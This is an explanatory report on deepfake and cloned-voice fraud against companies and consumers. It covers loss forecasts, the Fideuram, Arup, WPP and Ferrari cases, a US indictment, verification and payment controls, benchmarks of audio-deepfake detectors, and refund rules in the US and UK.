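Deloitte's forecast has so far been close for online crime as a whole. Its predicted growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023 would have brought losses to about $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 4.3% of those losses, so the total could reach $40 billion without deepfakes being the main cause.

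The forecast for business losses looks much too high. In its aggressive scenario, losses to email fraud that uses generative AI reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. Losses to all business email compromise rose only from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3 billion in 2025, so they would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach that figure, even if every case involved AI.

Companies that sell defenses have often presented the forecast as a measure of deepfake crime. DuckDuckGoose's *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime* says "deepfake-enabled financial crime" is up from $12.3 billion in 2023, although that figure covers much more than deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Incode says account recovery deepfake fraud soft spot in expanded attack surface* says Deloitte estimates that AI-driven fraud has already caused nearly $40 billion in losses.

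The figure reappeared on October 18, shortly before the CBS News report, when CaraComp's *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026) called deepfake fraud "a $40 billion problem". It cited a report by identifAI, which Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* describes as a deepfake detection company. CaraComp traced the figure to Deloitte and warned that part of it was "a forecast, not a receipt," but all of the $40 billion is a forecast for a year that hasn't started.

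## What happened in the largest corporate cases?

In February 2026 criminals stole about €95 million ($108 million) from the Italian private bank Fideuram, apparently with the help of a cloned voice. That is more than four times the loss in the best-known earlier case, a 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup. In both cases, someone with access to the company's money believed that a superior had ordered the payments. Hong Kong police and Arup itself have said that the 2024 fraud used deepfakes. The evidence that the Fideuram fraud used one comes from unnamed sources and press accounts of a criminal investigation, and nobody has confirmed that a famous 2019 case did.

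### The theft from Fideuram

Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the theft on September 25, seven months after it happened. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gave much the same account later that day, citing two unnamed sources. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

The fullest account in the Italian press is Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows Corriere's reconstruction. Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers to secure an international deal, claiming that technical problems kept Intesa from paying directly, so a subsidiary had to do it.

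Molesini then received a phone call from someone claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian office of the law firm A&O Shearman and would supposedly act as intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi personally, and the voice sounded right. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details. Molesini asked Fideuram's finance director to start the transfers, most of which went to China and Hong Kong.

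AI seems to have played a small but important part in this case. The sources describe only one cloned voice, the lawyer's. There was no video, and the criminals didn't need AI for the WhatsApp message or the emails.

Neither bank has explained which internal checks failed, but the sequence of events suggests one weakness. The finance director's instructions really did come from the chairman, Molesini, so calling him to confirm them would not have exposed the fraud. To detect it, someone had to contact Messina or Nastasi on a number already known to be theirs. The amount also may not have raised suspicion. According to Il Post, nearly €100 million is normal for this kind of deal, and Fideuram manages €450 billion.

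Fideuram noticed irregularities soon after the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports that the bank got more than €40 million blocked in China, and that in May an Italian judge ordered a freeze on another €13 million in Portugal. The criminals had already converted much of the rest into cryptocurrency.

Reuters puts the recovered money at roughly €53 million and il Giornale at €59 million, but both report that €36 million is missing. Only il Giornale's figures add up to €95 million.

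Fideuram's accounts may also reflect the loss. According to Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), a repost from the newspaper La Verità, the bank set aside €38 million in the first half of 2026 for charges unrelated to ordinary business, compared with nothing a year earlier. That is close to the missing €36 million, but the charges aren't labelled as fraud.

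The claim that the voice was a clone is plausible but unproven. Molesini recognized the voice, which suggests the imitation was good but doesn't show how the criminals made it. Nobody seems to have published a recording or a technical analysis. Milan prosecutors have one suspect, a 48-year-old man, and are looking for the rest of the group. Molesini, who resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons, is not under investigation.

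The same prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds that reportedly used cloned voices. In one, a manager authorized about €24 million in transfers in May, and the money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. Authorities have recovered part of the money in both cases, and for now they are treating all three investigations as separate.

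### The $129 million indictment

On November 5, 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of stealing about $129 million from companies around the world. The total is larger than Fideuram's loss but is spread over many victims. No public account links the two cases, and the Milan suspect's age doesn't match any of the three defendants' ages.

*The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) describes a method much like the one used on Fideuram. A fake chief executive told an employee about a confidential transaction and sent them to a fake lawyer, supposedly at a large international firm, who gave instructions for the payment. Security specialists call this CEO fraud, a form of business email compromise.

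Palmer was unsure whether the criminals had used deepfakes of the lawyers or just posed as them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), prosecutors allege that the group imitated the voices or images of both executives and lawyers between 2024 and 2026. In its announcement, the Justice Department calls the technology "super intelligence" and doesn't name any tools.

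The accusations have not been tested in court. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) also reported that police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain, and that all three are awaiting extradition. A trial could provide much better evidence than the public has on most deepfake frauds, because prosecutors would have to show how the group made the calls.

### Arup in Hong Kong

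In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a request for a secret transaction in a message supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but the criminals then invited the employee to a video meeting with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office about a week after the first contact.

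Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company. Arup identified itself as the victim that May and confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Some accounts still misidentify the victim. Il Post, for example, describes it as a major financial institution in Hong Kong.

The police account of the Arup case suggests that the criminals used prepared video, although people often cite the case as proof that criminals can run a live meeting full of deepfakes. A senior officer, Baron Chan, believed the criminals had downloaded videos of the executives in advance and used AI to add voices. The employee was asked for a self-introduction but had little real conversation with the others, who gave orders and ended the meeting. The criminals then kept in touch through messages, emails and one-to-one video calls.

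Arup is the clearest of these cases in which a deepfake changed the outcome, because the employee had correctly distrusted the written request until the deepfake meeting removed that doubt.

### The 2019 energy company case

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice. The head of a British energy company, which the newspaper didn't name, took a call that seemed to come from the chief executive of its German parent. The caller wanted €220,000 ($243,000) sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The British executive recognized the boss's slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and arranged the payment.

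The criminals called again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the victim had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number. According to The Washington Post, the fake boss called while the victim was on the phone with the real one. The company didn't make the second payment, but the money from the first had already moved from Hungary to Mexico and other places.

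The claim about AI came from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed that the criminals had used commercial voice software, and found that such software could realistically copy his own voice. That test showed only that AI could have been used. Investigators identified no suspects, and there seems to be no published recording or forensic report. A skilled human impersonator remains a reasonable explanation, especially as cloning a voice was much harder in 2019.

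The case is still widely cited as the first big deepfake fraud. It is better described as a suspected one.

### Attempts that failed

In May 2024, The Guardian reported an attempted fraud against the advertising group WPP. Criminals set up a WhatsApp account with a photo of its chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of WPP's agencies. In the meeting, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of another senior executive, and posed as Read in the text chat. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, intending to get money and personal details.

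WPP credited the "vigilance" of its staff, including the executive the criminals had approached, but didn't explain how they recognized the scam. Possible clues included the unfamiliar WhatsApp account, a supposed chief executive who typed but never spoke, and the odd request. Read later warned colleagues to be suspicious of any secret acquisition or payment.

Two months later, fraudsters targeted the carmaker Ferrari. Bloomberg reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, then a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including a southern Italian accent. The executive noticed a slightly metallic tone and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

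### Successful and failed attempts compared

| Case | Whom the criminals imitated | Main channels | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy company, 2019 | Parent company's chief executive | Phone | $243,000 |
| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer and colleagues | Written message, video meeting | About $25 million |
| WPP, 2024 | Chief executive and another executive | WhatsApp, Teams meeting | None |
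| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive | WhatsApp, phone | None |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Parent company's chief executive and a lawyer | WhatsApp, phone, email | €95 million, with €36 million still missing |

All five attempts relied on authority. In the three that succeeded, the order also seemed to come from a parent company or a distant head office. Even a chairman or chief executive takes instructions from a parent company, and the victim couldn't easily check the order in person.

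The criminals also faked people who could reassure a careful employee seeking a second opinion. At Fideuram this was the lawyer, and at Arup it was the colleagues on the video call.

Fraudsters often, but not always, demanded secrecy and speed. They told the Arup employee that the transaction was confidential, which discouraged the employee from asking colleagues about it, but that fraud lasted about a week. The energy company's executive was given an hour to pay. Accounts of the Fideuram theft mention urgency but no demand for secrecy, though a deal handled by an outside lawyer may have seemed confidential anyway.

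Once the victim was convinced, little prevented the payment. At Arup, one employee made 15 transfers without being stopped. The Fideuram case involved at least two people, but the second was following the first's orders, so the criminals had to deceive only one.

The fakes in the failed attempts don't seem to have been much worse than those in the successful ones. The Ferrari executive heard something odd in the voice but had to ask a question to be sure. The energy company case is stronger evidence, because the same criminals used the same voice on the same victim and succeeded only once. By the third call, the victim had evidence that didn't depend on the caller's voice.

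A weakness of this comparison is that companies have good reason to publicize attempts that their staff stopped and to hide those that worked. Nobody knows how many employees asked a sensible question and were fooled by the answer.

### Why most losses are much smaller

Fraud cases become famous because the loss is huge or the method is new, so the best-known ones are a poor guide to ordinary fraud. A victim's size also limits its loss. A bank that handles deals of €100 million can lose €95 million in a few transfers, but most companies don't have that much money.

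One very large theft can distort the average loss. In 2025, the FBI received 135 complaints about business email compromise that mentioned AI, with an average loss of about $224,000. Adding a single theft the size of Fideuram's would raise that average to about $1 million. The $243,000 lost in the 2019 fraud is much closer to the FBI's average than the losses at Arup or Fideuram.

Annual totals have the same problem. Palmer cites an analysis by Surfshark, which sells online privacy software, that puts deepfake fraud losses at $35 million in 2020 and over $1 billion in 2025. Palmer adds that the $129 million in the US indictment is almost four times the 2020 total, but this compares thefts over more than a year and a half with losses in a single year. The Fideuram theft alone is three times the 2020 total.

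Headlines also tend to give the amount stolen rather than the final loss. Fideuram has yet to recover about 38% of what it sent. Reuters reports that the Italian businessman Massimo Moratti recovered all of the nearly €1 million he sent in 2025 to criminals who had used AI to imitate a government minister's voice.

The indictment shows the range of losses better, because it covers many victims of one alleged group. A British financial technology company lost the most, over $11.5 million. A pet food company in Florida lost $5.2 million, a healthcare group in Missouri $4.8 million and a bank in Rhode Island $2.7 million. These four losses make up less than a fifth of the total.

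According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the group targeted thousands of companies. With at least 2,000 targets, the alleged $129 million averages less than $65,000 per company, and most probably lost nothing.

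## What protects consumers and companies?

The best protection against a deepfake scam is to confirm the request through a channel the criminal doesn't control, which works no matter how convincing the fake is. Detection software improved quickly in 2026, but good results on clean recordings don't show how well it handles phone calls or fakes from social media. A victim's right to a refund depends on the country. British banks must refund most people tricked into transferring money to scammers, while American banks generally don't have to.

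### Checking the channel instead of the voice

In a call-back check, someone who receives a request confirms it by contacting the supposed sender on a number or channel already known to be theirs. A criminal can copy a daughter's voice and make her number appear on her parents' screen, but if the parents hang up and dial her number, they reach the real daughter and don't have to judge whether the first voice was hers.

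People can be very sure they recognize a voice, even when the caller is an impostor. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) quotes someone whose grandfather took a call from an impostor posing as the grandchild. The impostor claimed to have had a car breakdown on a trip. The grandchild recalled, "Grandpa said there was no doubt."

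The check can fail if the phone number is false, and a scammer or a search engine may supply a false one. Brookman cites a *Washington Post* report that scammers easily got Google to show fake customer service numbers for companies such as Delta and Coinbase. The number on the back of a bank card is safer. A criminal who has taken over the real person's phone number or email account could also answer the check, though that requires a second attack.

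For emergencies, Ferraro advises families and close colleagues to agree on a secret word that an impersonator wouldn't know. The word helps when the real person can't be reached, but everyone has to remember it under stress. A scammer can also explain its absence by saying the relative is hurt, or by putting a fake lawyer on the line. A personal question can also work, as it did at Ferrari, if the answer isn't on social media.

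Nobody seems to have published a trial measuring how many deepfake scams these checks prevent. The case for them is based on how they work and on a few well-known scam attempts that failed.

### Controls on company payments

If two people must approve a large transfer, criminals have to deceive both. This safeguard fails when the second person simply follows the first one's orders, as apparently happened at Fideuram, so the second approver has to check the request with its original source.

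A delay before an unusual payment gives someone time to notice the fraud, and a payment limit caps how much one deceived employee can send. Both slow legitimate payments, so companies tend to allow exceptions for urgent deals, and scammers nearly always say their requests are urgent. A limit should apply to the total an employee sends, because criminals can split a theft into many transfers.

When a supplier seems to send new bank details, staff should confirm the change with a contact already on file. That doesn't help if the supplier is new or if criminals have already altered the file.

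Some callers want access rather than money, and may pose as technical support and ask an employee to read out a login code. Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or physical security key, replaces the code with a device that proves the user's identity only to the genuine website. The weak point is account recovery, because a criminal can call the help desk, claim to have lost the device and ask for a reset. Secure login also doesn't stop criminals from tricking a logged-in employee into paying them.

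Staff training has had little measured effect. In an eight-month study of about 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, training lowered the failure rate on mock phishing emails by only 1.7 percentage points. Cloned-voice calls may differ from phishing emails, but training also helped people only slightly in recognizing fake voices in listening experiments.

### Gartner's advice

On September 22, 2026, as its security conference opened in London, Gartner advised companies to stop teaching employees to "spot the fake". Poireault reports that Gartner wants companies to routinely verify every consequential request, on any channel. Ferraro's more traditional advice to older people includes calling official numbers, but also looking for mismatched earrings and listening for odd intonation. The listening experiments support Gartner's advice, because people gave much the same reasons for right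 answers as for wrong ones.

Gartner also told companies to update their incident playbooks, which set out who does what during an attack. The playbooks should cover impersonation that combines several media, such as a text message followed by a cloned voice. They should also cover AI agents that criminals have compromised or misused.

Security teams should compare reports of suspicious calls with password resets, payments, new devices and changes in access rights. A strange call to the help desk may look harmless until someone notices that an executive's password changed ten minutes later. Acting quickly matters because banks can sometimes still block the money, as Fideuram's partial recovery shows.

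71% of organizations had not run exercises for AI incidents, according to ISACA, a professional association (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

Insurers have their own reason to prefer procedures. Hinton (2026), in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*, points out that an insurer can read a documented call-back procedure but can't tell whether an employee found a voice convincing. But a document doesn't prove that anyone follows the procedure. Hinton also mentions a failed insurance claim in which the application form listed a login control that was absent when the loss happened.

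### How detection software works

Detection software looks for traces that synthesis leaves in sound or images. Developers train a program on many genuine and artificial recordings until it can tell them apart. In audio, the traces may be irregularities in the mix of frequencies, too slight for most listeners to notice. In video, they may be a blurred edge around a replaced face, inconsistent lighting, or mouth movements that don't match the words.

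The program gives each recording a score and labels it fake if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real recordings as fake.

New generators can leave traces that a detection program wasn't trained on. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) found that different types of detector fail on different new generators, so a program that does well against one may miss audio from another. Compression also removes evidence, and a traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so traces outside that range never reach the listener.

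### Vendors' claims and independent tests

According to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, nearly every vendor advertises about 99% accuracy, measured on recordings the vendor chose. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, started a common test in May 2026 with 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half made by about 25 speech generators. Podonos keeps the correct answers secret.

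Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the October 29 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. All three work for the winner, Neural Defend. Their figures for Pindrop and Hive match those in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, published in June.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
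| Resemble AI DETECT-World | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| Pindrop | 96.3% | 6.2% |
| Hive | 69.5% | 2.4% |
| Reality Defender (excluding the 17% of clips it rejected) | 96.4% | 53.7% |

Only five of the 18 commercial detectors reached 99% accuracy, but the lowest error rate fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October. Most of the 18 did far better than people do in listening experiments.

False alarms matter a great deal to a bank that screens every call. Suppose again that 10 of every 1,000 calls use a fake voice. With Pindrop's rates, the bank would get about 10 correct alarms and 61 false ones, compared with 10 correct and one false with Neural Defend's.

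Customers have reason to expect worse results in practice. Podonos no longer runs new commercial entries itself. Vendors process the clips and send in their answers, so a customer may not get the same performance. The genuine clips come from three public speech collections, which vendors could have used in training. Resemble AI's detector may also have benefited because some of the fakes come from Chatterbox, a generator the company makes.

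Resemble AI's detector came first in DFBench (2025), another test on unfamiliar recordings. It caught 98.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine clips, a much higher false alarm rate than the company's newer model had in the Podonos test.

Fakes from social media are much harder to detect. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 11 academic detectors on recordings of 180 public figures in 14 languages, collected from seven platforms. They measured each detector's equal error rate, the share of fakes it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

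Nine of the 11 detectors had equal error rates below 8% on a standard laboratory test, but all 11 had rates between 40% and 50% on the social media recordings. One detector's rate rose from 0.15% to 49.4%, which is close to guessing. Li and colleagues identified some of the fakes by their implausible content rather than an explicit label, so a few may be genuine, but that could hardly explain so large an increase.

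Commercial detectors seem to perform better on fakes from outside the laboratory. Another Neural Defend report, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), cites a test on audio that circulated in 2024, in which the best of eight commercial detectors was 89% accurate.

There is less independent evidence for phone calls. Podonos has made phone-quality versions of its clips, but no results were public when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote their report in November. Neural Defend says its detector was at least 99.69% accurate in all 12 compression and telephone conditions of a public test, but it measured this itself.

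Better training data can help detectors catch fake voices. According to a summary of *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, researchers trained detectors on fake voices sent through phone networks. This improved accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on a real-world test, and helped more than using a larger model.

A detector also has to work during the call. *SENTRY* (2026) argues that most current systems analyze recordings afterwards, when the money may already be gone. Neural Defend reports needing about a tenth of a second per clip, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. The software also needs access to the audio. That is easy for a bank's call center but harder for a grandparent, who would need their phone or phone company to provide it.

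### Why labels don't stop a phone call

Some companies attach information to AI-generated media about how it was made. Ferraro describes "content credentials", data that are stored with a file and make later changes to it difficult to hide. Newspapers could use these credentials to check photographs, and social networks could use them to label advertisements.

A phone call carries only sound, so the victim has no file credentials to check. A criminal can also choose a tool that doesn't label its output as AI-generated. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether a voice is real, and people who get used to labels might even trust unlabeled audio more.

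### Who bears the loss in the United States

An American consumer's right to a refund depends largely on who made the payment. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank must generally cover an electronic transfer that someone else made from a consumer's account without permission, though the consumer may have to bear a limited share of the loss. This includes cases where a scammer tricks the consumer into revealing a password and then moves the money.

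Banks generally owe nothing to victims who make the transfer themselves after hearing a cloned voice. Regulation E also doesn't protect companies, and different rules cover most bank wires. A company may have insurance, but Hinton notes that coverage can depend on policy wording written before synthetic voices existed.

Since April 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited posing as a business or government agency, for example by pretending to work for a bank. The rule makes it easier for the FTC to pursue scammers. The FTC also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, which Ferraro still described as a proposal in July 2026. A scammer who poses as someone's grandson therefore doesn't break the rule, although taking the money is still fraud.

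In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling gives regulators and state prosecutors another way to act against mass calls like the fake Biden message, but it is unlikely to deter criminals abroad who are already committing fraud.

Members of Congress introduced several relevant bills in 2025. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would create a task force on AI in the financial sector, and the AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. Neither would make banks refund victims. A 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would have made the sending and receiving banks refund victims and share the cost. Ferraro told the Senate committee in July 2026 that there was still no national law on deepfakes,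 though several states had their own.

### Mandatory refunds in the UK

Since October 7, 2024, the UK has required payment firms to refund victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. The rule applies whether or not the criminal used a deepfake. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They must refund up to £85,000 per claim, may deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who took too little care. Very small businesses and charities are also eligible, but companies the size of Arup are not.

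In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in reimbursable claims, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

The regulator also commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which gives a lower refund rate of 65%, up from 54% before the rule. Its analysis includes losses that the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. This gap in coverage could matter a lot to deepfake victims, because investment scams, which often involve cryptocurrency, made up most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

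The rule was also meant to encourage prevention. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance.

The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, credits the scheme with the decline. Frontier Economics is more careful, because the scheme reached every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Still, fraud fell most at the firms where rates had been highest, which suggests that the scheme was an important cause. Some criminals may have moved to payments it doesn't cover.

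### The argument over refunds

American banks object that refunds for payments customers approved themselves would make people careless and invite false claims. They also say banks would have to pay for scams that start on social networks and phone lines. Consumer groups reply that banks run the payment systems and hold the accounts that receive stolen money, so banks will do more to stop fraud if they share the losses.

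The British results give little support to the fear that refunds make customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026. In a survey of more than 1,500 UK adults covered in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, victims who had received refunds said they felt more vigilant.

But this evidence is limited. A low rejection rate could mean that firms are lenient, and people may overstate their own caution. Frontier Economics also cites survey evidence that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. The rest couldn't have become careless because of it, but their behavior could change as more of them learn about it.

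The banks have a stronger case that other companies should pay too. David Geale, the regulator's managing director, called for a "step-change" from technology and phone companies. Brookman also wants clearer accountability for voice-cloning companies, after Consumer Reports found that many of their products could clone a voice from public recordings with few safeguards. Such rules would make cloning less convenient for criminals, but they could still run free tools on their own computers.
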